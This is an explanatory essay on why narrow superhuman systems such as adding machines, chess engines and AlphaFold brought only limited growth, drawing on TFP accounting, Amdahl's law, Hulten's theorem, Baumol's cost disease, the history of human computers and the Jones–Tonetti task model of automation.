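# Why narrow superhuman systems produced limited economic and scientific transformation

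## What counts as superhuman and what counts as transformation

A narrow system is a machine or program that does one kind of task and can't do others without being rebuilt. It is superhuman if it does its task better than the best people by a stated measure, such as speed, cost, accuracy or wins. Calculators are superhuman at arithmetic, chess engines at chess, and Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold at predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats machine superiority in all three areas as settled.

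Machines have outpaced office clerks at arithmetic for more than a century, a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and AlphaFold's breakthrough came in 2020. Throughout, income per person in the United States kept growing at about 2% a year. In *The Facts of Economic Growth*, Jones (2015) shows that it rose nearly seventeenfold, from around $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, and that growth was nearly steady except during the Great Depression. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) still puts US growth at roughly 2% a year over 150 years.

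Computers make the puzzle harder because they are general-purpose. A desktop machine now has 100 million times more transistors than one in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a post by the economist Timothy Taylor on the Conversable Economist blog, asks what a reader in 1970 would have predicted if told how cheap computing would become. Few would have guessed that growth would carry on as before. How surprising this is depends on what "superhuman" and "transformation" mean, and people use both words loosely.

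### Three ways to beat a person

A calculator does a job that people already do, only faster and more cheaply, and how much faster depends on the person. Kojima's *The Japanese Abacus, Its Use and Theory* recounts a 1946 contest in occupied Japan between Kiyoshi Matsuzaki, a champion abacus operator from the postal savings bureau, and Thomas Wood, an American private ranked as the country's most expert operator of the electric calculator. Matsuzaki won at addition, subtraction, division and a mixed problem, while Wood won only at multiplication. The century of machine superiority therefore holds only if the comparison is with an ordinary clerk using a pencil rather than a champion using an abacus.

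*The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2001) estimates that computing became perhaps ten times more efficient in the century before the Second World War, and that computer power then grew by an average of 55% a year from 1940 to 2001. A later version, *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, puts the total improvement since manual calculation at between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion times, depending on the standard. The calculator changed the price of arithmetic, which firms once paid for by the hour and now get for almost nothing.

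A chess engine is superhuman in another sense, because it beats the best person in a contest. Even specialists disagree about where the line falls. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* counts Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997, as an early superhuman system. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which classifies systems by how well they perform and how widely, reserves the word for systems that outperform every human. It places Deep Blue one level lower, at the level of at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults, and places Stockfish, a later chess engine, and AlphaFold at the top level. It describes these placements as approximate. "Superhuman at chess" can therefore mean either beating one champion in one match or outplaying everyone alive. The same table classifies calculator software as "No AI", since a machine can be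 far better than people at a task without anyone thinking it intelligent.

AlphaFold can predict a protein's folded shape from a list of several hundred amino acids, which no person could do unaided. Biologists had found shapes by experiment or estimated them with weaker software. AlphaFold therefore predicts structures more accurately than the most capable scientists, but the more relevant comparison is with laboratory instruments.

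How much a superhuman system can change depends partly on what it produces. Cheaper arithmetic saves money that people were already spending on calculation, but winning a game produces no such saving. A predicted protein structure is a new input to other people's work, and its value depends on what they can make from it.

### Narrow and general

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that excellent performance at one type of task is not a reason to assume ability at others, although the two often go together in people. They reject a single scale of intelligence running from narrow programs through humans to superintelligence, because there are many possible goals and environments and no principled way to weigh them into one number. They point out that the smartest chess program could not find its way to city hall. *Keep the Future Human*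 (2023) similarly defines narrow AI as excelling in its own domain but unable to transfer what it has learned, and includes chess programs and AlphaFold among its examples.

Unlike narrow systems, a leading model of 2026 can write software, draft contracts and work on mathematical proofs without being rebuilt for each task. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, recall that when economists assembled a volume on AI in 2019, they wrote mainly about systems that excelled at specific tasks. Since then, general-purpose language models have arrived, along with agents that can assist or replace people in many professions.

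The older cases are precedents for general models only where the two are alike. Results from both go to the same laboratories, regulators and offices, and where those are slow, the history of narrow systems is good evidence about what happens next. But that history is poor evidence about the effects of breadth, since we can infer little about a model that can do both chess and bookkeeping from a chess engine that never learned bookkeeping. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI systems to combine superhuman ability in some domains with subhuman performance in others, so a general model may still be superhuman at three tasks in a particular workplace and useless at the fourth, which would make it much like a narrow tool there.

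### How large a change counts

Much writing on AI takes its yardstick from Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than)" the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that leaves a lot to judgement, Karnofsky adds a more detailed definition, which a system can meet in any of three ways:

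- It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- It could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs in the world or more than half of all wages.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

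Only the test about jobs and wages requires breadth across the economy. Karnofsky says that AI could be transformative by being superior in a fairly small number of domains. The definition therefore allows a narrow system to qualify, and whether any has come close is a question of fact.

The bar for transformation is higher than most readers assume. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser complains that people hear the phrase and think of the "4th industrial revolution" discussed at business conferences. To correct them, Muehlhauser charts six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the first industrial revolution is much larger than any other on the charts, including those that followed the Black Death, both world wars, and the second and third industrial revolutions.

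According to Jones's 2015 paper, income per person in Western Europe and the United States grew 0.15% a year between 1500 and 1820, 1.24% a year from then to 1900, and 1.94% a year from 1900 to 2006. Income doubles in about 460 years at the first rate and about 36 years at the last. Transformative impact means a change in the economy or society on this scale, and its clearest sign is a lasting jump in the growth rate.

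A lasting rise in the growth rate is different from a one-off gain in income. Suppose income starts at 100 and grows 2% a year, reaching 200 after 35 years. An invention that makes everyone 5% richer once would raise that to 210, while one that lifts growth to 3% a year from the start would raise it to 281, and the gap would keep widening. Almost every useful tool produces some one-off gain.

Electricity fell short of this standard. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, propose a finer scale. They call a technology narrowly transformative if it irreversibly changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. It is transformative if the change reaches most important parts of life, as with electricity, and radically transformative if the change matches the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky's definition corresponds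 to the radical level, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no clear evidence that any single technology has reached it, though clusters of technologies have. If US growth stayed near 2% after electricity, the internal combustion engine and the computer, then narrowness cannot be the whole reason it also stayed there after chess engines.

Steady growth does not show that the inventions were unimportant, either. Conversable Economist suggests that the economy may have needed all of them to keep growing at 2% a year. Small gains are also hard to detect because growth varies from period to period. Jones reports average growth of 1.82% a year between 1973 and 1995, 2.55% between 1995 and 2001, and 1.72% from 2001 to 2007. A tool that made the country half a percent richer over ten years would add about 0.05 percentage points to annual growth, which is too little to detect among swings of that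 size. The steady long-run trend therefore rules out a second Industrial Revolution, but it cannot distinguish a modest gain from no gain.

Scientific transformation needs its own measure, and the natural one is faster discovery across many fields. Making one step in one field almost instantaneous does not meet it. Karnofsky's example is a system that analyses the literature, generates hypotheses and designs experiments to test them, with a speed-up like that of the Scientific Revolution. AlphaFold performs one step in that sequence for one kind of object. Karnofsky also allows for a system that accelerates a single, highly important area of science, but it would have to accelerate the area as a whole, and the results would have to change society.

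Faster science does not necessarily lead to faster income growth. In Muehlhauser's charts, the Scientific Revolution of the seventeenth century is a far smaller event than the Industrial Revolution. A program could greatly speed up research while living standards barely changed for a long time.

### Productivity and TFP

Productivity is output divided by the inputs used to produce it. Take a bakery with ten bakers and two ovens that makes 1,000 loaves a day, or 100 loaves per baker. If the owner buys two more ovens and output rises to 1,260, each baker now accounts for 126 loaves because the bakery has more equipment, even though its methods haven't changed. Now suppose the owner keeps the original ten bakers and two ovens, and a better way of preparing the dough raises output to 1,100. Labour and capital are unchanged, so the 10% increase in output is a rise in total factor productivity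 (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined.

In its simplest form the relation is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, A is TFP, and α, between zero and one, sets how strongly output responds to capital. With α at one third, doubling the ovens multiplies output by the cube root of 2, about 1.26, which is where the 1,260 loaves came from. Nobody observes A directly. Statisticians measure output, capital and labour, and credit to A whatever growth the other two leave unexplained. Technical progress ends up there, but so do wasted resources and plain errors of measurement. Jones recalls an old label for this residual, the "measure of our ignorance".

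Output per hour in US private business grew 2.5% a year between 1948 and 2013, and Jones attributes 2.0 points of that to the residual, TFP. This method counts the investment that technical progress sets off as part of TFP's contribution, so other tables show lower figures. That contribution was 3.2 points a year until 1973, fell to 0.8 for 1973–1990, and recovered to 2.3 in the late 1990s.

Economists have also used TFP to set a threshold for transformation. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, define transformative AI as AI that increases TFP growth by at least three to five times the historical average. Applied to Jones's 2.0 points, that threshold would be 6 to 10 points a year. TFP growth recovered in the late 1990s as information technology spread, but it did not regain its pace of the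 1950s and 1960s.

### Small, slow or unmeasured

Someone who says a narrow system had limited impact may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The effect may have been small. On this reading, the tool is in full use and the statistics are roughly right, but the gain was modest because the task was a modest part of what people do. Jones's 2026 paper gives the example of matrix inversion, which computers do very quickly, although people still have to decide which matrix to invert. If this is correct, waiting will not make the gain larger.

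The effect may also have been slow. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that general-purpose technologies, which spread to many uses across the economy, usually need many complementary innovations before they noticeably raise productivity. Agrawal and colleagues describe a similar lag inside firms, where managers take time to redesign work around a new supply of expertise. US productivity roughly fits this pattern. Reed College's *Case of the Day*, a teaching page on information technology, describes two decades of weak productivity growth after 1973 while computers spread, followed by strong growth from the mid-1990s. But the strong growth did not last, and an explanation based on delay has to account for that too. By Jones's figures, the contribution of TFP fell to 1.1 points a year in 2007–2013. The recession explains much of the weakness in those years, but some economists date the TFP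 slowdown to 2003.

The third possibility is that the gain occurred but official statistics did not capture it. Nordhaus finds that the price of computing, measured by performance, fell much faster than official figures show. Agrawal and colleagues summarise work by Coyle and Poquiz on what gross domestic product (GDP) leaves out, such as free digital goods and improvements in the quality of personalised services. Conversable Economist adds that the main benefit of AI in research might be longer healthy lives, which could matter more to people than its effect on growth. But statisticians have always missed some gains, and a constant error lowers measured growth by the same amount every year. Mismeasurement could therefore hide an acceleration only if the error had grown.

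The three readings fit some cases better than others. Calculating machines have been around for more than a century, so delay is a weak explanation in their case. It is more plausible for AlphaFold, which has had six years, a short time for anything that has to pass through a laboratory and a clinic. Free chess engines already give their users pleasure and instruction, little of which is counted in GDP.

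## How much one task can add when it becomes almost free

A machine that speeds up one task can save at most the time or money people were spending on that task. If the calculator had little effect on growth, this limit may be the reason, because adding up figures was never a large part of economic activity.

### One clerk and one adding machine

In 1909 the Burroughs Adding Machine Company, an American manufacturer, reported that a clerk took nine minutes to list and add a long column of figures by hand, and a minute and a half with one of its machines. Nordhaus, who reproduces the comparison, puts the machine at about six times as fast. Burroughs sold the machines, so the figure may overstate their advantage.

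Suppose the clerk works nine hours a day, three of them adding and six on letters, filing and customers. The machine cuts the three hours to thirty minutes, so the old day's work now takes six and a half hours, and the clerk can do 38% more in nine hours (9/6.5 = 1.38). A machine that added instantly would still leave six hours of other work, so output would rise by 50%. The first machine already provides most of that gain, and further improvements in adding can save at most the remaining half-hour.

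The general formula is

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

where s is the task's share of the original time and k is how many times faster the task becomes. As k grows without limit, the total approaches 1/(1 − s). For the clerk, s is one third and the ceiling is 1.5.

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl of IBM. In his 1967 paper *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*, Amdahl argued against relying on many processors working side by side. About 40% of the instructions computers ran were housekeeping, such as moving data, and these had to run one after another. If engineers halved the housekeeping, the remaining 20% would limit the machine to five times its old speed. If they cut it by two thirds, which Amdahl thought highly improbable, the limit would be about seven times. He made this argument in words, and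 the formula came later.

### From one desk to a whole economy

Most workers are not clerks, so adding numbers makes up a small share of the economy's costs. If that share is 1%, a sixfold speed-up raises total output by 0.84%, and an infinite speed-up raises it by 1.01%. Either way, the gain comes once, and growth then returns to its old rate.

Economists have a more general version of this rule. Hulten (1978), in *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs*, showed how to add up productivity gains from industries that buy from and sell to one another. In modern notation,

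d log TFP = Σ λᵢ × d log Aᵢ

where d log Aᵢ is a small proportional change in industry i's productivity and λᵢ is that industry's sales divided by GDP. For a single task with no complicated supply chain, λ is the cost share. If adding makes up 1% of costs and becomes 10% more productive, the economy gains about 0.1%.

In a perfectly competitive economy, spending on a good measures how much a small change in it matters, because every buyer pays what a little more of the good is worth to them. The result doesn't depend on how easily buyers can find substitutes, how long the supply chains are or how quickly workers can change jobs. Baqaee (2025), in *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy*, explains that this is surprising because one would expect all three to matter.

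The rule is less reliable for large changes. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, compare electricity production with the retailer Walmart, each with sales of roughly 4% of US GDP. Hulten's theorem gives them equal weight, but a large loss of electricity would do far more damage. An industry's sales as a share of GDP change as the shock grows. Oil sales rose from 2% of world GDP in 1972 to almost 8% in 1980, after a series of supply shocks. A further loss of the same size would then have done about four times as much damage.

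To apply the theorem to a sixfold improvement, we have to treat it as a long series of small improvements and use adding's share of costs at each step. The result then depends on how people respond to the lower price. They might do the same amount of adding as before, as Amdahl's law assumes, so that its share of costs shrinks. Or they might keep spending 1% of their budget on adding and buy more of it as the price falls. Baqaee and Farhi show that the theorem is exact for changes of any size when shares stay constant, as they do in the production function used earlier for the bakery. The table compares the two responses.

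| Improvement in adding | Gain in output if the amount of adding stays fixed | Gain in output if adding stays at 1% of costs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09% | 0.10% |
| 6 times | 0.84% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 times | 1.01% | 7.2% |
| 7.1 trillion times | 1.01% | 34% |

The two columns hardly differ for small improvements, but for enormous ones the second is more than thirty times the first, because each doubling adds another 0.7% as long as people find uses for the extra calculations. How much use they find depends partly on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another.

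### Two centuries of cheaper arithmetic

The last row of the table roughly matches the fall in the price of calculation between 1850 and 2006. Nordhaus compared the price and performance of 253 devices with those of a person using pencil and paper. One unit of manual computing is the speed of someone who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. The inflation-adjusted price of a calculation has fallen by a factor of about seven trillion since the days of manual calculation, which is towards the lower end of the range given earlier.

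A comparison over such a long period is open to doubt because the early figures measure addition and the later ones measure complicated programs. Nordhaus checked it by having an ordinary 1.7 GHz Dell computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. At this arithmetic, the Dell was 470 billion times as powerful as a person, compared with 410 billion in the index. The figures for machines built before 1945 are much less reliable, and estimates for the same device can differ by a factor of three.

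Even a seven-trillion-fold fall in the price of arithmetic adds little to growth if arithmetic is a small share of the economy. If people keep buying enough extra arithmetic to hold its share at 1%, the economy gains 34% over 156 years. That is about 0.19 percentage points a year, less than a tenth of normal US growth. If people had done only the sums they did in 1850, the economy would have gained 1% in total.

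Calculators contributed very little of the improvement in computing, since the gain before the Second World War was only about tenfold. Computing productivity grew by around 3% a year over this long first stage, probably close to the average for the whole economy. The typical device of 1900–1939 did a calculation for about a fifth of the manual cost. If adding makes up 1% of costs and the amount of adding is fixed, that saving is worth 0.8% of output. Over forty years, this is 0.02 percentage points a year, too little to detect in the growth statistics.

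The 1% is an illustration, but production figures suggest it is about the right size. Nordhaus estimates that manufacturers had built a total of about 1,500 calculating devices by 1890, 8,200 by 1900, 130,000 by 1910 and 910,000 by 1920. Burroughs alone went from 286 machines sold in 1895 to 15,763 in 1909, according to the Early Office Museum. If all 910,000 machines were still working in the United States in 1920, and each served one clerk who would otherwise have spent a third of the day adding, they would have taken over the work of about 300,000 people, or 0.7% of a workforce of roughly 42 million. This estimate is rough because some machines were abroad or scrapped, while others served several clerks.

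The same figures are evidence against slow adoption as an explanation. Production of calculators rose more than a hundredfold between the 1890s and the 1910s, so offices were clearly willing to buy them and did not take long to see their use.

### The people who did the arithmetic

For some workers, arithmetic was most of the job. Until the middle of the twentieth century, a "computer" was normally a person who did calculations, according to Communications of the ACM. These people worked for observatories, armies, telephone companies and aircraft laboratories, and a machine could change their work far more than it changed a shop clerk's.

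Charles Babbage, the English designer of mechanical computers, made an early estimate of how much mechanising calculation could raise output. Grier (2001), in *The Human Computer and the Birth of the Information Age*, describes how the engineer Gaspard de Prony produced nineteen volumes of mathematical tables for revolutionary France. A few mathematicians broke the work down into additions and subtractions, and about eighty people who knew little other mathematics did the sums, which took nearly six years. Babbage claimed that his Difference Engine, which was never completed in his lifetime, would have cut de Prony's workforce from 96 to 12, an eightfold rise in output per person. In an office that prepared astronomical tables in the early 1950s, about a third of the staff were astronomers and the rest did calculations. By Amdahl's law, mechanising every calculation there could at most have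 tripled output per person.

These are large gains, but few people worked as human computers. Smithsonian magazine's *Before Computers Were Machines, They Were Women* (2026) notes that many of them appear only in personnel records that nobody has preserved or digitised, so the surviving counts are mostly for single offices. About sixty computers worked on ballistics at the US Army's Aberdeen Proving Ground during the First World War. The aeronautical laboratory at Langley, Virginia, had 75 women computers in 1942, according to NASA. The Mathematical Tables Project, a work-relief scheme set up in 1938, became the largest computing organisation in the world, and NIST, the US standards institute, puts its peak staff at about 450. Even a hundred organisations of that size would have employed less than 0.1% of an American workforce of more than 50 million.

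The occupation of human computer survived several decades of mechanical calculation. At Langley, human computers read measurements off graphs, worked through formulas on desk calculators and plotted the results. The calculator did each multiplication, but a person still decided which numbers to enter and what to do next. Demand for their work grew through both world wars. A single shell trajectory took 30 to 40 hours by hand, and gunners needed whole books of them. The wars explain much of this growth, so the increase is weak evidence that faster arithmetic created jobs for human computers.

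The Mathematical Tables Project kept using hand methods because, Grier explains, the government required labour-intensive methods to employ as many people as possible. *Before computers, there were these humans*, the Christian Science Monitor's review of Grier's later book on the subject, says the project still employed more than 300 human computers in 1940, half of them using pencil and paper.

Electronic computers ended human computing as an occupation, but accounts differ on when. According to Grier, it was declining fast by 1952. According to the Monitor, machines did nearly all the work by the 1960s, while Smithsonian magazine describes teams of human computers as common until the 1980s. The decline was probably gradual, because electronic machines were scarce for years. NASA's *NACA Computers* describes three offices with about 65 to 70 women at a wind tunnel in Cleveland in 1957, which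 makes an abrupt end in the early 1950s unlikely.

Some human computers went on to work with the new machines. Six women from the Army's computing staff operated ENIAC, an early electronic computer, by setting switches and plugging in cables. Dorothy Vaughan, who had led a segregated unit of Black women computers at Langley, became an expert in the programming language Fortran and helped others make the same move. Others checked programs by recalculating results by hand. At the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, "engineer" replaced "computer" as the job title around 1970. Historians can trace these careers because they went well, so they are a poor guide to what happened to the other human computers.

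### New uses for cheap arithmetic

Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same work. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reported results for three engineering problems on a machine with 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories. Between 0.4% and 0.8% of the work had to run in sequence, so Amdahl's law would have limited the speed-up to about 110 to 200 times. Gustafson's group achieved speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021 times by making the problems larger as they used more processors. Engineers who get a faster computer usually run a more detailed simulation in the same amount of time, and the processors can share most of the added work.

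Gustafson therefore held the running time fixed and let the problem grow:

scaled speed-up = (1 − s) + s × k

Here s is the share of time that the accelerated task takes up after the machine arrives. If our clerk still adds for three hours a day, but six times as fast, the clerk does arithmetic that would have taken eighteen hours with a pencil. With the six hours of other work, the clerk now does in a nine-hour day what used to take 24 hours, a speed-up of 2.67 instead of 1.38.

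But the shop is 2.67 times as productive only if the extra sums are as valuable as the old ones, and the owner was presumably already paying for the most useful sums when arithmetic was expensive. Nordhaus similarly argues that as the cost of computing fell, the value of an additional calculation probably fell just as fast. In the United States, machine computing power per hour worked rose from about a thousandth of a manual unit in 1900 to about one unit by the middle of the century and about a trillion by 2005. Computing clearly did not become a trillion times more valuable to the average worker between mid-century and 2005.

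The new uses were still real. The Burroughs Adding Machine Company's *Cost Keeping Short Cuts* (1911) promoted adding machines for cost accounting, where a firm works out what each product costs to make. Scientific and military calculations followed, including those for forecasting the weather and designing atomic weapons. Medical scans and email came later.

As uses multiplied, computing took up more of the economy even while its price collapsed. Computers, software and office equipment made up 0.1% of the capital stock in 1945 and 2.3% in 2000. Nordhaus's fragmentary data for 1900 suggest that calculating equipment's share was then about a twentieth of its 1945 level. The same rate of improvement therefore had a much larger effect on the economy in 2000 than in 1945, and Nordhaus thinks this is why better computers mattered to the whole economy only late in the century. These figures cover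 only capital. Before machines, the cost of arithmetic was mostly clerks' wages, so part of the increase is equipment replacing people.

Cost shares also miss some of the value of things that did not exist before. Baqaee reports that each 1% of suppliers a Belgian manufacturer gained lowered its unit costs by about 0.3%, whereas Hulten's theorem predicts no effect. The arrival and departure of suppliers could plausibly account for around half of Belgium's productivity growth between 2002 and 2018. If an invention makes new businesses possible, its initial share of costs may understate its value.

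### When the machine stopped being narrow

Until the Second World War, nearly all commercial calculating machines did nothing but add. The tabulator that Herman Hollerith built for the 1890 census was narrower still and could only count people by category. Nordhaus finds a sharp break in the trend around 1945, when designers began to build machines that could store their own instructions. Owners could give these computers a different job by changing the program. Most of the trillionfold improvement came after this break, so it was largely an improvement in general-purpose machines.

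A programmable computer raises s as well as k. Suppose the clerk's machine could also take over two hours of billing and record-keeping at six times the old speed. Five hours of work would shrink to fifty minutes, the other four hours would stay the same, and output would rise by 86%. Even an infinitely fast adding machine would raise output by only 50%.

Economists now apply the same rule to AI. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) estimates AI's effect on productivity from the fraction of tasks it affects and the average cost saving on each. *AI Economics* (2026) expresses this effect as the product of four numbers: the share of wages paid for tasks that AI can do, the fraction of those tasks where it is worth using, labour's share of income, and the productivity gain per task.

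Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) used the company's own model, Claude, to estimate time savings in 100,000 conversations. By these estimates, the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without help, and Claude cut the time by about 80%. This fivefold speed-up is slightly less than Burroughs reported for its adding machine in 1909. Yet Anthropic projected an extra 1.8 percentage points of US labour productivity growth a year, because conversations with Claude cover far more kinds of work than adding does. Anthropic later roughly halved the estimate after counting how often the model failed at the tasks, as The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports.

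## How slow tasks hold back fast ones

How much a seven-trillion-fold fall in the price of arithmetic adds to output depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. The gain is 1% at σ = 0, 2% at σ = 0.5, about 10% at σ = 0.9 and 34% at σ = 1, so most of the increase comes as σ gets close to 1.

When σ is below 1, tasks are complements. A result needs all of them, and the slow ones limit what the fast ones can add. Economists call the slow task a bottleneck or a weak link.

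In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that a string quartet takes as many players and as many minutes to perform as it did when it was written. Factory workers produce far more per hour than they used to, and their wages rise. Musicians' pay has to rise too, or they would leave for other jobs, so concerts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Because of this effect, known as Baumol's cost disease, activities that improve quickly take up a shrinking share of spending as they get cheaper, and the growth of the whole economy drifts towards the pace of the slow ones.

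Michael Kremer's O-ring theory of 1993 takes its name from the rubber seals on the space shuttle Challenger. As Conversable Economist recounts, the seals turned brittle at a record-cold launch in 1986 and leaked, and the shuttle exploded. Kremer's model multiplies together the quality of every step in a process. Suppose a product takes ten steps and workers get each one right 95% of the time. About 60% of the products come out sound. A machine that never fails at one of the steps raises that to 63%, and no further improvement in the machine can help. Charles Jones adds the supply chains that broke during the Covid-19 pandemic, and the machines from the company ASML that chipmakers depend on. (The same dependence makes a single link worth attacking.)

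### The task model

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build a model of weak links and fit it to American data. Output combines a large number of tasks:

Y = (Σ αᵢ × Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done, αᵢ is its importance, and σ lies between 0 and 1. The formula is easier to follow at σ = 0.5, where both exponents become −1. Take a firm with two equally important tasks, designing and building, and suppose it does 100 units of each. Its output is

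Y = 1 / (0.5/100 + 0.5/100) = 100

If the firm doubles its designing, output rises to 133. If designing becomes unlimited, the first fraction falls to zero and output rises to 200. It can't rise further because the second fraction remains, and the firm can't use more designs than it can build.

Within each task, people and machines can replace each other completely, and the firm uses whichever costs less per unit. A worker who finishes 40 units a day for $100 costs $2.50 a unit. A machine that finishes 30 units a day and rents for $60 costs $2 a unit, so the firm uses the machine even though it is slower. Automation in this model is the switch from worker to machine. A firm can therefore automate a task with a machine that isn't superhuman at it, or leave a superhuman machine unused because it costs too much.

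If machines improve smoothly, firms switch a task from people to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The benefit comes afterwards, because the task then improves at the speed of machines instead of the speed of people. To illustrate how slowly people improve, Jones and Tonetti suggest that a graduate today, without a computer, is probably not much better at inverting matrices or writing essays than a graduate of 1950.

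### What an unlimited task is worth

Each task contributes one term to the sum in the formula. In a competitive market, that term's fraction of the sum equals the task's cost share, s. Because the exponent is negative, the term gets smaller as the task becomes more plentiful, and it disappears once the task is unlimited. The sum is then 1 − s times its old value. Raising this to the outer power gives the change in output:

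output is multiplied by (1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

This version holds everything else fixed, so the people and equipment that used to do the task now do nothing. If they move to the remaining tasks, inputs that were 1 − s of the total become all of it, and there is 1/(1 − s) times as much of every other task. Output rises by that further factor:

output is multiplied by (1 − s)^(−1/(1 − σ))

The second formula also follows from a model by a different economist, Benjamin Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). In the model, a laboratory has a fixed research budget and can shift money between machines and people as machines improve.

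At σ = 0, the second formula becomes 1/(1 − s), which is Amdahl's limit for the clerk with the adding machine. The first formula then gives no gain, because in that formula the clerk is idle for the hours saved.

Charles Jones's favourite example is software, which makes up about 2% of the US economy. He tells audiences that infinite software would make the country only 2% richer, which is the result of the first formula at σ = 0.5. If the people and equipment it frees find other work, the gain is about 4%. The table covers other values of σ and a much larger block of work, the cognitive tasks that a remote worker with a computer could do. Labour receives about two thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of this pays for such tasks.

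| σ | Unlimited software (2% of costs), other inputs fixed | Unlimited software, freed inputs move | Unlimited cognitive work (a third of costs), other inputs fixed | Unlimited cognitive work, freed inputs move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | × 1.009 | × 1.03 | × 1.19 | × 1.8 |
| 0.5 | × 1.02 | × 1.04 | × 1.5 | × 2.25 |
| 0.75 | × 1.06 | × 1.08 | × 3.4 | × 5.1 |
| 0.9 | × 1.20 | × 1.22 | × 38 | × 58 |

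As σ approaches 1, the multipliers grow without limit. At σ = 0.99, unlimited software alone would make the economy more than seven times larger, and at σ = 1 an unlimited supply of any one task would make output infinite. Jones and Tonetti treat this as a reason to think σ must be below 1.

For software, the gain is small in both versions unless σ is high. For cognitive work, the two versions give very different results. At σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, output rises by less than a fifth if no inputs move to other tasks and by nearly four fifths if they all can. The low figure assumes that a third of the economy's inputs stay idle permanently, while the high one assumes that displaced accountants can wire houses and nurse patients as productively as the people already doing it. The real gain is presumably in between, and closer to the high figure as people retrain.

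Conversable Economist reports a similar illustration from the published version of Charles Jones's essay, in which AI replaces half of all inputs and GDP rises by 19%. The fixed-inputs formula gives the same figure at σ = 0.2. Jones also says that making 17 of 20 links infinitely strong "can have modest effects". But if the links have equal cost shares and σ is 0.3, output more than doubles under the formula, a one-time gain that most people would not call modest.

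The scarce tasks also become more valuable. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said we should stop training radiologists. Jones points out that there are now more radiologists than there were then, and that they earn more. Reading scans is one of several things they do, and a machine that speeds it up makes the rest of the job worth more. Workers gain this way only while some of the job remains. Jones expects taxi drivers to lose from self-driving cars, which would take over all their tasks.

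### Automation since 1950

If one unlimited task is worth so little, it may seem strange that economies grow through automation at all. Jones and Tonetti approach this by splitting TFP growth into two parts:

TFP growth = improvement in people and everything else + (capital's share of income × how much faster machines improve than people)

In US private business, total factor productivity (TFP) grew 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023, and capital received 35% of income on average. Machines improved at their tasks an estimated 3.6 percentage points a year faster, at least, than people did at theirs. Multiplying 3.6 by 0.35 gives about 1.3 points a year, slightly more than all of TFP growth, so people and all other sources together contributed about −0.1 points.

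The estimate requires knowing what fraction of tasks machines did in each period, which no statistical office records. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to search the literature but used ChatGPT's Deep Research instead. For the car industry, their first prompt asked for 100 essential tasks, such as engine assembly and windshield installation. Each had to be a task that people could do in principle and that carmakers did both in 1950 and today. A second prompt asked how automated each task was every ten years from 1957 to 2017. They then took a simple average across the tasks.

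By this method, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023, which means they took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

Jones and Tonetti then imagine that firms stopped handing new tasks to machines in 1950. Machines keep improving at their historical speed, but only on the one-third of tasks they already do. Those tasks get cheaper and, with σ below 1, take up a shrinking share of total spending. By 2023 capital's share of income is almost zero, compared with 42% in reality. Nearly all spending goes to tasks done by people, who are barely improving at them, which is an extreme form of Baumol's disease. TFP growth is 87% lower than it actually was.

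Smaller sectors show the same pattern over shorter periods. Freezing automation in 1987 would have removed about half of later TFP growth in retail and software, 57% in car manufacturing and 20% in computers. In agriculture, a freeze in 1950 would have removed 28%.

If this is right, each automation added little to growth on its own, but together they produced most of it. An invention like the adding machine mattered less as its task got cheaper, so the economy needed a steady supply of new ones to keep growing at the same rate.

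The 87% figure is much less secure than the logic behind it. In a January 2026 version, Jones and Tonetti reported that freezing automation would have removed "essentially all" TFP growth. They spoke at Princeton a month later, and Balsinde (2026), summarizing the talk in *Past Automation and Future AI*, writes that automation accounts for around half of past growth. The March version gives 87%. The result also depends on σ. At 0.1 the loss falls to 57%, and at 0.5 it rises to 134%, meaning productivity would have shrunk.

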